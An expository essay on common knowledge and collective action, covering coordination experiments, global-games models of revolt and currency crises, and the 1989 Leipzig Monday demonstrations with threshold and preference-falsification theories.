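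Each participant received 30 cents and was told she was in a group of six. She could put the whole sum into a common pot or keep it. If enough people contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six, including those who had given nothing. If too few contributed, the contributors lost their money. The number required was two, four or six, depending on the group.

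The number of contributors needed determines which game the group is playing. Each contribution to a successful pot returns 10 cents to every member. If all six must contribute, each gets 60 cents when everyone does, so this is an assurance game. If only two are needed, two contributors get 20 cents each, less than the 30 they started with, and any further contributor also gives up more than she gets back. Contributing therefore never pays, and the group has a free-rider problem. If four are needed, contributing pays only for someone who expects exactly three others to do it.

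Some participants read that everyone had seen the same instructions and that everyone knew this. Others learned the threshold but read that only they knew it for certain. In the first two experiments, a third set of participants played without a threshold.

| Experiment | Contributed with common knowledge | Contributed with private knowledge | Contributed with no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 50% |
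| 2 | 80% | 74% | 66% |
| 3 | 83% | 78% | – |

The gains of five to seven points are small compared with the loudspeaker's effect on the bakers, but they matter more when a group needs everyone to contribute. In the first experiment, when the threshold was six people, 78% contributed with common knowledge and 65% with private knowledge. If six such people are grouped at random, the chance that all of them contribute is about 23% with common knowledge and 8% with private knowledge. In the third experiment, the corresponding chances are about 38% and 24%.

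Contributing was not profitable on average, even at the highest contribution rate in any of the experiments, 85%. To break even, a person who can keep 30 cents or contribute for a chance at 60 needs at least a 50% chance that all five others will contribute. If each of them contributes with probability 0.85, that chance is 44%.

Deutchman thinks common knowledge works by making people more confident that others will contribute. Participants with common knowledge predicted more contributors, and in the second and third experiments they rated their certainty higher, by about 9 and 10 points on a 100-point scale. Once Deutchman took the predicted number of contributors into account, common knowledge made no significant further difference. This fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, because people who have decided to contribute may assume that others will too.

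In the first experiment, common knowledge also raised contributions from 70% to 78% when only two contributors were needed. Expectations about payoffs cannot explain this increase, because contributing in that case could not increase a participant's own payoff, whatever the others did. Perhaps people wanted to do their share as long as they thought others would.

### Seeing a network and hearing from it

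Chwe's model of protest assumes that people work out what is common knowledge from the pattern of friendships around them. Korkmaz, Capra and colleagues tested this assumption in *Coordination and Common Knowledge on Communication Networks* (2018). Each of 165 online participants joined a group with four computer programs that followed the model's predictions, without knowing that the other members were programs.

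Staying out earned 50 units. Joining earned 150 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise. Participants with a low threshold needed one other person to join, and those with a high threshold needed three. Some saw only their own connections and their neighbours' thresholds, while others saw the whole network and everyone's threshold. About half could also exchange messages saying whether they would join.

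In a group where everyone is connected to everyone else, a participant with a high threshold who sees the whole network can tell that all five members have the same information and that all five would gain by joining, so the model predicts that she will join. If she sees only her own connections, she cannot tell what her neighbours know about each other, and the model predicts that she will stay out. Without messages, between 61% and 79% joined in the first case, depending on the neighbours' thresholds, and between 59% and 79% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. As in the Canteen Dilemma, people did not deduce for themselves whether they had common knowledge.

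Messages had a large effect on participation, and sometimes reduced it. Among low-threshold participants who saw only their own connections, and whose four neighbours all had high thresholds, 86% joined when nobody could communicate, but 18% joined when the programs could truthfully announce that they would stay out. When low-threshold participants could see all of a fully connected network, messages raised participation from between 79% and 95% to nearly 100%.

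Korkmaz and colleagues attribute the high participation without messages to unrealistic optimism. The payoffs suggest a more reasonable motive, since joining was worth the risk for anyone who thought the chance of success was at least one in three. The people in Chwe's model, by contrast, join only when they are certain of success. The messages are also an imperfect test of common knowledge, because the senders announced what they were going to do. Someone who hears that four others will stay at home has enough reason to stay at home too, regardless of what they know about her.

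### When public advice did no better

The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment in Rome. In *You better play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had 90 students play 13 rounds in pairs that changed at random. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. She earned 6 units plus the lower of the two numbers, minus the difference between her own number and the lower one. Two players who both chose 7 earned 13 each, and two who both chose 1 earned 7 each. A player who chose 7 when her partner chose 1 earned only 1.

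After three rounds, most of the students received advice to choose 7, with the explanation that both players would then earn the most possible. They differed in how much they knew about who else had the advice.

| How the advice arrived | Level of knowledge | Pairs in which both chose 7, rounds 4 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 13.8% |
| On each player's own screen | Each knows it | 27.3% |
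| Partners send it to each other and confirm receipt | Each also knows that the other knows it | 52% |
| The experimenter reads it aloud | Common knowledge | 28.8% |

Devetag and colleagues found that private advice on a screen worked about as well as a public announcement, and that exchanging the advice worked far better than either. They had expected success to rise with each level.

A reviewer of the paper noticed that a player who sends "we suggest you to pick 7" to her partner may seem to be making the suggestion herself, and perhaps promising to follow it. So Devetag and colleagues ran the exchange again with wording that made clear the advice came only from the experimenter. The advantage over the public announcement disappeared. The 52% therefore probably reflects a sense of commitment between partners rather than an advantage of two levels of knowledge over common knowledge.

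Private advice did as well as public advice, perhaps because the students who received it privately assumed that everyone had received the same thing, as their forecasts suggest. The announcement was also at a disadvantage because the experimenter read it aloud only once, while the screens repeated the advice every round. Even in the first round after the advice, though, 60% of the students who had heard it read aloud chose 7, compared with 80% of those who exchanged messages. Only 18 students heard the announcement, so chance could also have hidden a moderate effect.

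A more important difference from the bakers is that the students all had the table of payoffs in front of them and had heard the instructions read aloud, so nobody had to wonder whether the others knew that choosing 7 together was best. The advice only drew attention to that fact. A baker who isn't sure that the butcher has heard the price, by contrast, has a definite reason to expect no hot dogs. This helps explain why publicity did more for the bakers than for the students in Rome.

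Other experiments with advice have had mixed results. Devetag and colleagues describe one from 2009 in which earlier players left advice for later, large groups. Groups reached the best outcome only when somebody read the advice aloud. When each player read it silently, knowing that everyone else could see it too, groups ended up with the worst outcome. A similar experiment the following year used groups of five whose members kept changing. In that experiment, a recommendation failed whether or not anyone read it aloud, and people reached the best outcome only when a larger bonus was publicly announced.

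### How a finite mind recognises common knowledge

Nobody can hold an endless series of beliefs in mind, so the people who responded to the loudspeaker must have recognised common knowledge in some other way. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people follow a few levels of who knows what, and otherwise assume that when something happens in front of everyone, everyone knows that everyone knows it. This is close to Lewis's idea that common knowledge starts from a public basis.

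In their first study, 60 people read short stories. In one, Edward and his neighbour Sally are watering their garden together when a car crashes in front of them. In another version, Edward is alone, and Sally hears from her roommate about the crash and that Edward saw it. Participants then rated how certain they were that Edward had various thoughts, such as that a car had crashed, or that Sally knew he was aware of it. Longer thoughts had four and six layers of one person knowing what the other knew.

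When the event was public, average certainty was 87.7% for the event itself. It was lower for layered thoughts but hardly fell as layers were added, from 76.2% for two layers to 74.1% for four and 72.5% for six. Participants were much less willing to attribute layered thoughts to Edward if Sally had learned about the crash without his knowledge.

The researchers also showed participants a sentence with 18 layers of belief, which nobody could follow. Participants had to side with one of three commentators. The first said that such beliefs held no matter how many layers were added, the second said that they did not, and the third said that there was no way to tell. For public events, 63.3% sided with the first commentator, compared with 23.3% when only one character knew about the other. In a second study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who see a student spill coffee. When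 the guards were in plain view of each other, 89.5% accepted that the beliefs held through endless layers, compared with 17.5% when each guard had seen the spill but not the other guard.

An earlier experiment by Pinker and James Lee, described by the Association for Psychological Science, fits this account. In one of its stories, a man driving a colleague home from dinner either hints that she might like the view from his balcony or openly proposes sex. After the hint, readers became less certain with each added layer of what the two believed about each other's beliefs. After the open proposal, readers stayed equally certain at every layer, since neither person could pretend not to know what it meant.

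People also made the opposite error. Even when neither guard could see the other, participants were on average 30% to 36% certain that the guards held layered beliefs they had no grounds for. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people tend to infer common knowledge from a little shared knowledge. That would help explain the confidence of the coffee drinkers in the Canteen Dilemma, who knew that both had arrived in time and assumed that this was common knowledge.

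These two studies measured the beliefs people attribute to characters, and nobody in them had to decide whether to act with anyone else. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that a public event could prompt people to coordinate without any reasoning about beliefs. Corals, for example, release their eggs and sperm together at the full moon, though they have no concept of what other corals know. The bakers who heard the loudspeaker may likewise have responded to the fact that it was public, without considering what the butcher thought of them.

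### Language-model agents

The same uncertainty would arise in an experiment with AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps. An agent that joins after seeing others join may only be copying them, without considering what they know or expect.

Testing whether such agents reason about each other's beliefs would require an experiment like the butcher-and-baker task. The experimenter would give every agent the same facts and show it the same behaviour by others, varying only whether the news came privately or in a broadcast that every agent knew they had all received. If they joined at different rates in the two conditions, that would show that they respond to publicity. As with the bakers, further tests would be needed to show that they do so by thinking about what the others believe.

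## A revolt against a government of unknown strength

In most of these experiments, the players knew how many people had to cooperate for joint action to succeed. Citizens considering a revolt usually have to guess, because they do not know how much pressure the government can withstand. Economists study this problem with global games, coordination games in which each player sees a slightly different private signal of how hard success is. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to currency crises in 1998. In these games, slight private uncertainty about the government's strength can stop a revolt that everyone would gain from.

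### When everyone knows the government's strength

Suppose a very large number of citizens each choose whether to revolt or stay at home. The government has strength *s* and falls if the share of citizens who revolt is at least *s*. A citizen who revolts loses *c*, a number between 0 and 1, whatever the outcome, and gains 1 if the government falls. A citizen who stays at home gains and loses nothing. A citizen therefore revolts if she thinks the probability of success is at least *c*. If *c* is 0.6, her threshold is the same as Ann's.

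A government whose strength *s* is 0 or less falls even if nobody revolts, and one whose strength is above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between these extremes, if *s* is common knowledge, two outcomes are stable. Everyone may revolt, because each citizen gains 0.4 by joining a revolt that will succeed, or everyone may stay at home, because a citizen who revolts alone loses 0.6. As with Ann and Ben, the payoffs do not determine which outcome occurs.

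### The cutoff

Now suppose nobody knows *s*, but each citizen privately sees a signal *x* equal to *s* plus a random error. The errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. Before seeing their signals, citizens consider every strength equally likely. Suppose each citizen revolts if their signal is at or below a cutoff *x*\*, and let *s*\* be the strength of the strongest government that falls. Two conditions determine *x*\* and *s*\*. Both use Φ(*z*), the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*.

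The marginal government, whose strength is exactly *s*\*, faces just enough people to bring it down. A citizen's signal is below the cutoff with probability Φ((*x*\* − *s*\*)/*σ*), which in a very large population is also the share who revolt. So

*s*\* = Φ((*x*\* − *s*\*)/*σ*).

The marginal citizen, whose signal is exactly *x*\*, is indifferent between revolting and staying at home. She must therefore think that the government will fall with probability *c*:

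Φ((*s*\* − *x*\*)/*σ*) = *c*.

The expressions inside Φ differ only in sign, and Φ(−*z*) = 1 − Φ(*z*), so *s*\* = 1 − *c* whatever the size of the errors.

If *c* is 0.6, *s*\* is 0.4. Governments with a strength between 0.4 and 1 survive, although a united revolt would topple them and leave every citizen better off. The table below shows what happens when *σ* is 0.05, which puts the cutoff for signals at 0.387.

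| Government's strength | Share who revolt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 96% | Falls |
| 0.35 | 77% | Falls |
| 0.40 | 40% | Just falls |
| 0.45 | 11% | Survives |
| 0.50 | 1% | Survives |

When the government's strength is 0.45, about 95% of citizens have a signal within 0.1 of the true value. Almost all of them can tell that the revolt would need less than 60% of the population to succeed, yet nearly nine in ten stay at home.

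### Why a little doubt has such a large effect

A citizen with an accurate signal has little doubt about the government's strength, but she remains unsure how her signal compares with other people's. This uncertainty matters because some citizens will stay at home whatever they expect others to do. When *σ* is 0.05, someone whose signal is above 0.987 believes that even a unanimous revolt would fail with probability greater than 0.4, so she stays at home.

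Without these people, governments stronger than 0.918 are safe even if everyone with a lower signal revolts. Citizens with signals above 0.905 then have too little chance of success to revolt, and without them, governments stronger than 0.853 are safe. The next step lowers this threshold to 0.798, and the process continues down to 0.4.

A similar process works upwards from the weakest governments. People with signals below −0.013 revolt regardless of what others do, because they think the government will probably collapse on its own. Their revolt brings down governments of strength up to 0.064, which persuades people with slightly higher signals to join, and so on up to 0.4. The two processes meet there, so only one outcome remains. More accurate signals make each step shorter, but the steps still end at 0.4.

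Like the induction in the email game, this argument needs a starting point. If it were common knowledge that the government's strength was between 0 and 1, each citizen's best choice would always depend on what the others did, and a revolt by everyone would again be stable. The possibility of an invincible government therefore matters even to citizens who are almost certain that theirs can be defeated.

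Citizens can reach the same decision with much less reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, point out that a person cannot infer from her own signal how it ranks among all the signals. The marginal citizen therefore thinks that the share of people with lower signals, who will revolt, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Suppose every citizen assumed this about the share who will revolt. Each would then put the chance of success at 1 − *s*, using her own estimate of *s*, and revolt if that was at least *c*. When the errors are small, this rule gives the same cutoff as the full argument.

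If a citizen instead assumed that each of the others tossed a coin to decide whether to revolt, she would feel sure of defeating a government of strength 0.45, because almost exactly half of a very large crowd would revolt. The marginal citizen cannot be sure, because her signal may be misleadingly low, in which case most of the others have higher signals and will stay at home.

### Risk dominance

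With only two players, the marginal player thinks the other will act with probability 0.5. The action that does better on average under this belief is called risk dominant. For Ann, joining is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and staying out is worth 3, so staying out is risk dominant even though both players would earn more if they both joined.

Carlsson and van Damme showed that this comparison determines the outcome in a wide class of two-person games. If a game has two stable outcomes and each player sees the payoffs with a small private error, rational players end up at the risk-dominant outcome as the errors shrink towards zero.

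Suppose Ann and Ben are not quite sure what staying out is worth. The value could be above 5 or below 0, and each privately estimates it. Each then joins only if their own estimate is below 2.5. If the estimates are accurate, both stay out when the true value is 3 and both join when it is 2. In the email game, too, they could join when staying out was worth 2 but not when it was worth 3.

The citizens might solve the problem by telling each other their estimates, but only if they are honest. Morris and Shin find that honest announcements can produce the best outcome if neither citizen benefits when the other joins and she stays out. A citizen who would be glad to see the government fall while she stayed safely at home does benefit, so she has a reason to exaggerate how weak it is.

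### Public news

Citizens may also share a source of information, such as a broadcast. Suppose everyone hears a public report *y* about the government's strength, which also contains a random error. Let *α* be the precision of the report and *β* the precision of each private signal, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the error. The conditions for the marginal government and the marginal citizen become

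*s*\* = Φ(√*β* (*x*\* − *s*\*))

and

Φ(√(*α* + *β*) (*s*\* − (*αy* + *βx*\*)/(*α* + *β*))) = *c*.

Eliminating *x*\* leaves

*α*(*s*\* − *y*) − √*β* Φ⁻¹(*s*\*) = √(*α* + *β*) Φ⁻¹(*c*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If *α* is at most √(2π) times √*β*, or about 2.5√*β*, the left side falls steadily as *s*\* rises, so there is only one solution. If *α* is larger, some reports allow several. Morris and Shin derive a condition of the same form for a game about investment.

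Because of the square root, a public report can make several outcomes possible again even when it is much less accurate than private signals. When private errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the public error's standard deviation only has to be below about 0.14. When the private standard deviation shrinks to 0.01, the public one has to be below about 0.06, which is still about six times the private one.

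Suppose the private error is 0.05, the public error is 0.1, and the government's reported strength is 0.45. Every government weaker than about 0.99 falls if citizens expect others to revolt, but only those weaker than about 0.01 fall if citizens expect others to stay at home. The report gives citizens similar expectations about what others have heard, but they cannot tell from it which outcome to expect. Even a public event that carries no information about the government could then determine whether it falls. *Sunspots in Global Games* explains that such events can guide people only when the game would have several stable outcomes without the events.

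A report can have a large effect even when only one outcome is possible. Suppose the public error is 0.2 and the private error is still 0.05, so each citizen gives the report only about 6% of the weight in estimating the government's strength. Lowering the report from 0.5 to 0.3 then lowers her estimate by about 0.01. But each citizen knows that everyone else has heard the report too, so the strongest government that would fall now has a strength of 0.49 instead of 0.31. A government of strength 0.4, for example, would survive after a report of 0.5 but fall after a report of 0.3.

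Morris and Shin call this extra influence the "publicity multiplier". They think it helps explain why financial markets react strongly to central-bank announcements that state the obvious. They also cite Chwe's study of Super Bowl television advertising, which is unusually expensive per viewer. Chwe found that the advertisers who pay extra for large audiences tend to sell products that people value more when others buy them, such as the Apple Macintosh. This is indirect evidence, since those advertisers may want large audiences for other reasons.

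The same effect gives a government a reason to control broadcasts. Edmond (2013), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, studied a revolt against a government that can manipulate what citizens learn. In the example above, a government of strength 0.4 that raised the report from 0.3 to 0.5 would save itself while barely changing anyone's estimate of its strength. The government gains only if citizens are unsure how much it distorted the report, because otherwise they could correct for the distortion.

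### A laboratory test

A currency crisis has the same structure as the revolt. Traders sell a currency whose exchange rate the central bank has fixed, and if enough of them sell, the bank gives up defending the rate. In Morris and Shin's model, when traders' errors are very small, extra reserves help the bank only by changing what traders expect of one another.

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, tested this situation in an experiment and found that participants behaved only slightly differently when information was public than when it was private. Their earlier working paper, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona, each with 15 students.

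The students chose repeatedly between a safe payment and a risky option. The risky option paid an amount *Y*, drawn at random from 10 to 90, if enough students chose it, and nothing otherwise. A higher *Y* also reduced the number of students needed. When *Y* was 50, for example, five of the 15 students had to choose the risky option in the easier version and eight in the harder one. In 13 sessions, everyone saw *Y*. In the other 12, each student saw a private number within 10 units of it.

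The table compares the predicted cutoff with the average level of *Y* above which the risky option succeeded. It excludes two sessions with students who had already taken part once.

| Safe payment | Version | Predicted cutoff with private information | Observed with private information | Observed with public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Easier | 32.4 | 29.4 | 26.6 |
| 20 | Harder | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
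| 50 | Easier | 61.0 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| 50 | Harder | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

As the theory predicted, cutoffs rose when the safe payment was higher and when success required more people. The theory predicted the level of the cutoffs less accurately, especially when the safe payment was 50, because the students took the risk more readily than it predicted. Each average for the easier version comes from only two sessions.

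Public information lowered the cutoff by about 2.5 units, which raised the chance that the risky option would succeed by about 3 percentage points. In the harder version with a safe payment of 20, most groups quickly settled on a cutoff and kept to it, even though any cutoff from 20 to 76 can be stable under public information, which could have made behaviour erratic. If anything, the outcome was slightly easier to predict with public information than with private.

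This effect is much smaller than the loudspeaker's effect on the bakers, perhaps because even the students with private numbers knew that everyone else had a number close to the truth. They also probably did not follow the long chain of reasoning that makes private errors so important in theory. In other experiments that Heinemann and colleagues cite, people managed no more than about three levels of beliefs about beliefs.

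With public information, the students behaved roughly as if each thought every other student had a two-thirds chance of choosing the risky option. Heinemann and colleagues chose this figure to fit the results, so it needs a separate test. Experience also seems to have mattered. Groups that had first played with a safe payment of 50 later accepted cutoffs about 5 units lower when the payment was 20. They may have gained confidence from seeing one another succeed at values of *Y* only slightly above 50.

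### When people share the same news

In the revolt described so far, only those who take part gain from success, so expecting more participants always encourages a citizen to join. If everyone benefits when the government falls, she also has a reason to leave the work to others. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) shows that giving people more similar information can then help or hurt collective action, depending on how hard the goal is. Information is more similar when each person learns as much about the facts as before but thinks it more likely that others have learned the same thing.

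The 2024 version of the article gives the example of Abe and Bob, who are working on a project that may or may not be worthwhile. If both work, they finish it. If only one works, he finishes it with probability *q*. Finishing the project raises each man's payoff by 1 if it is worthwhile, and each man who works lowers his own payoff by *c*. Good news arrives only when the project is worthwhile, and it may reach only one of them.

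Suppose Abe has received good news, and that Bob works only if he has received it too. If *r* is the probability that he has, Abe's work makes the difference between success and failure with probability

(1 − *q*)*r* + *q*(1 − *r*).

The following table uses a cost of 0.5, so Abe works only if this probability is at least 0.5.

| Chance that one person can finish alone | Probability that Abe's work is decisive if *r* = 0.4 | Probability that Abe's work is decisive if *r* = 0.8 |
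|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 (does not work) | 0.68 (works) |
| 0.8 | 0.56 (works) | 0.32 (does not work) |

When Abe and Bob get more similar news, Abe has more reason to expect Bob to work when he does. This reassures Abe if the project usually needs both of them, but if one person can usually finish it alone, he concludes that he can probably leave it to Bob.

Basak and colleagues extend this reasoning to two large groups facing a government. More similar information raises the highest stable level of participation when toppling the government takes many people, but can lower it when toppling the government takes few. This difference could reconcile a study of Russia, where protests were larger in cities whose residents used the same online network, with evidence of free-riding in Hong Kong.

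Basak and colleagues conclude that restricting the press helps strong governments but may expose weak ones to larger protests. This conclusion depends on their assumption that restrictions make citizens' information less similar. A government that closed every outlet except its own could make information more similar.

Without free-riding, more similar information makes a wider range of outcomes possible. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026), by the same three economists, discusses the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which many people blamed on depositors reading the same posts on Twitter. In their model, more similar information makes the largest possible run larger and the smallest possible run smaller. Depositors' expectations of each other still determine whether a large or small run occurs.

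They also warn that similarity is not the same as correlation. Suppose two depositors can each receive bad, middling or good news about their bank, and each plans to withdraw her money if her news is bad or middling. Their news can become more correlated overall while a depositor with middling news comes to think the other is more likely to have good news and leave her money in. She may then leave hers in too, which shrinks the largest possible run.

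A laboratory experiment published in July 2026, *Algorithm-Driven Information Similarity and Collective Action*, tested the theory with a task in which people could pay to report harmful online content. The experimenters removed the content only if enough people reported it. Giving participants more similar information lowered reporting by 17 percentage points when removal required few reports and raised it by 34 points when removal required many.

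These changes match the theory's main prediction, but at every threshold participants overestimated the chance that their own report would be decisive. More similar information changed their estimates in the right way only when the number of reports required was intermediate. Higher participation also led to more successful removals and left the group better off only in that case. When success required nearly everyone to report, similar information could encourage people to pay for reports that made no difference.

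## Leipzig, 1989: protest when private opinion is hidden

In a global game, citizens are unsure how strong the government is, but each knows that all the others would gain from its fall. East Germans in 1989 could not be sure that others would gain. Criticising the ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) in public was dangerous, so people mostly kept their criticism to themselves and those they trusted. They also knew about the revolt of June 1953. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), by the political scientist Susanne Lohmann, recounts that half a million people rose against the government, which put the revolt down by force. There were no more mass demonstrations for 36 years.

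### The first Mondays

A small congregation had met at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, about 1,200 people gathered there with banners calling for an open country, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* The police held back that evening because of the city's trade fair, but a week later they arrested 120 people outside the church. On 25 September, the police blocked the streets leading to the market. Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* describes how the crowd went the other way, met people waiting in the side streets, and marched along the city's ring road for the first time. About 5,000 people took part, and the surprised police let them pass.

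Anyone on the ring road that evening could see that thousands of others were willing to risk arrest, and that those others could see it too. People at home had to rely on what they heard. Few could safely arrange anything by telephone. Katrin Hattenhauer, one of the organisers, told the BBC in *East Germany 1989* that the authorities did not allow her a phone at home and would have listened in anyway. The fixed time and place partly made up for the difficulty of coordinating privately, because people who wanted to protest knew when and where others would gather without asking them.

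By 2 October the crowd had grown to between 8,000 and 20,000, according to Thomas Ahbe's introduction to bpb's *Redefreiheit* (2014). The marchers broke through a line of police and factory militia (armed units of workers under party control). Later that evening police with batons, dogs and water cannon charged a second crowd, and some demonstrators threw paving stones.

The police and militia also learned what the demonstrators were like. The Stasi, the secret police, recorded militiamen's complaints that their superiors had led them to expect hooligans, but they had seen a disciplined march. A conscript remembered "normal people" of every age, and a woman in tears with toys in her shopping bags.

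The authorities then tried to frighten people away. On 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter from a militia commander. According to *9 October in Leipzig*, the letter left no doubt that his men were ready to use violence. The next day, East Germany's fortieth anniversary, police arrested 210 people from a much smaller crowd and held them in horse stables.

### 9 October

The East German leader, Erich Honecker, ordered regional party chiefs to prevent any further unrest. According to Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*, the Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, Stasi, militia and soldiers, and the party sent another 5,000 people to argue with the demonstrators. Straßenburg planned to prevent a march from forming or, if that failed, to split it up, surround the parts and arrest the leaders. Hertle mentions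 no order to open fire, but the authorities openly threatened to use weapons, so anyone going into the centre had to consider that they might be shot.

The police had expected up to 50,000 people. After the prayers ended, tens of thousands appeared within 15 minutes, and between 6.15 and 6.30 p.m. they began to march. At 6.35 Straßenburg got the interior minister's agreement that his forces would only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting party chief in Leipzig, then ordered them to leave the marchers alone unless attacked. Hackenberg had also telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station. By the time Krenz rang back, the marchers had passed the station.

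Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989* gives Hackenberg more of the credit, saying he revoked the order on his own because nobody could reach Honecker. Both accounts still attribute the retreat to the size of the crowd. The government also struggled to get people to take part. Hertle reports that half the militiamen it called up stayed home or changed sides.

Public appeals may have helped keep the evening peaceful. Church groups had printed 30,000 leaflets against violence. Prominent citizens and party officials issued a joint call for calm, which went out on the radio and then over the city's loudspeakers. According to *Triumph der Gewaltlosigkeit in Leipzig*, from German History in Documents and Images, the joint appeal contributed to the outcome but did not decide it. People who heard it over the loudspeakers could at least assume that those around them had heard it too.

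Most accounts put the crowd at 70,000, and DW's *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany* (2019) gives 70,000 to 100,000. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, argues that the usual figure is plainly wrong and became accepted through careless handling of data. The exact number matters for fitting a mathematical model to the weekly turnout, but less for what people learned that night, which was that a very large crowd had defied the government and gone home unharmed.

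Honecker lost power on 18 October. Five days later, an estimated 250,000 people marched, according to *Montagsdemonstration in Leipzig (23. Oktober 1989)* from German History in Documents and Images. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall opened three days later.

### Granovetter's thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a few people can set off a large crowd. In his example, 100 people are in a square, and each will riot once a certain number of others have started. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the second person to join. Those two are enough for the third, and eventually all 100 riot.

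If the person with a threshold of 1 instead has a threshold of 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the original case and a lone troublemaker in this one, although the two crowds differ only in one person's threshold.

In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is at most *x*, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by step *t*. Then

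*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the crowd stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is just below 12.2, about six people riot. If it is just above, nearly everyone does. The average willingness to riot is the same in both cases.

Chance can have the same effect. Suppose that all thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Another 14% have exactly one person with a threshold of 0 but nobody with a threshold of 1, so only that one person riots. More than half of the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's mix of thresholds exactly.

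Real crowds may be less sensitive to small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome more predictable. In the crowd that stopped at one rioter, if each of the other 99 people has a 1% chance of joining on impulse, the probability that at least one does is 63%. One is enough to restart the chain and bring in everybody.

The Leipzig Mondays fit such a chain, with each crowd drawing in people whose thresholds the last one had reached, but so would almost any growing crowd, since nobody had measured the thresholds in advance. Granovetter's rioters also respond to a crowd they can see, whereas on 9 October people had to set out before they knew how many others would come. They could judge only from the previous Monday's turnout and a week of threats.

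Repeating the demonstration every week made that guess easier. Battaglini and Palfrey, in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, point out that early participation encourages others by raising their expectations, but people also have a reason to wait and watch. A cautious person in Leipzig could stay at home on 25 September, find out what had happened to the marchers, and decide again a week later, but only because other people had not waited.

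### Kuran's hidden preferences

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained where thresholds might come from and why they are so hard to observe. His article appeared in April 1989, a few months before the Leipzig marches.

Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the preference she expresses in public. He used the term "preference falsification" for cases where the two differ. She gives up some integrity if she lies about her views, but she may lose her job or her friends if she tells the truth. The penalty for telling the truth depends on how many others take the same side. She ignores her own effect on the government because one person's influence is negligible.

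Let *x* be her private preference, from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full support of the opposition, and let *S* be the share of people she expects to support the opposition openly. She joins them if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

Here *F* is the reward for siding with the opposition, *f* is the reward for siding with the government, and *N* is the value of being true to herself. (This *F* is unrelated to Granovetter's.) If each function equals the number in its brackets, the condition becomes *S* > 1 − *x*, so her participation threshold is lower the more she dislikes the government.

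Suppose 10% of citizens have an *x* of 1 and the other 90% have an *x* of 0.88. The first group opposes the government openly, while everyone else waits for open opposition to exceed 12%. The government appears to have the support of 90% of the population, yet hardly anyone wants it. If a minor incident leads people to expect 13% to join the opposition, the other 90% will join too, even though nobody's private opinion has changed.

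In Kuran's example, citizens could all know one another's private preferences and still stay quiet, just as Ann and Ben can both be willing and both stay out. Their silence doesn't depend on pluralistic ignorance, though people in East Germany may well have underestimated one another's discontent.

Kuran's evidence was that great revolutions have surprised the people best placed to foresee them. In September 1977, a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. After a revolution, people reveal the grievances they had been hiding, and historians can then make its success look inevitable. If Kuran is right, better historical explanations will not necessarily help predict the next revolution.

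### Lohmann's signals

Lohmann (1994) thought the marches also changed what people believed about the government itself. Her paper, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations in Leipzig from 1989 to 1991 and interpreted them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others did before them. Each citizen had some private experience of how badly the government behaved, and a large turnout revealed how common bad experiences were.

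On this account, what observers learn from a crowd depends on who is in it. Suppose that 2,000 committed dissidents always march, while each of 100,000 moderates marches only if she has had a bad experience of the government. If 5% of moderates have had one, 7,000 people march. If half have, 52,000 march. A crowd of 7,000 would be good news for the government, even if it was the largest in years. Observers would learn nothing about the moderates from another 2,000 known dissidents. The militiamen who expected hooligans and met ordinary families drew the same kind of conclusion from who was there.

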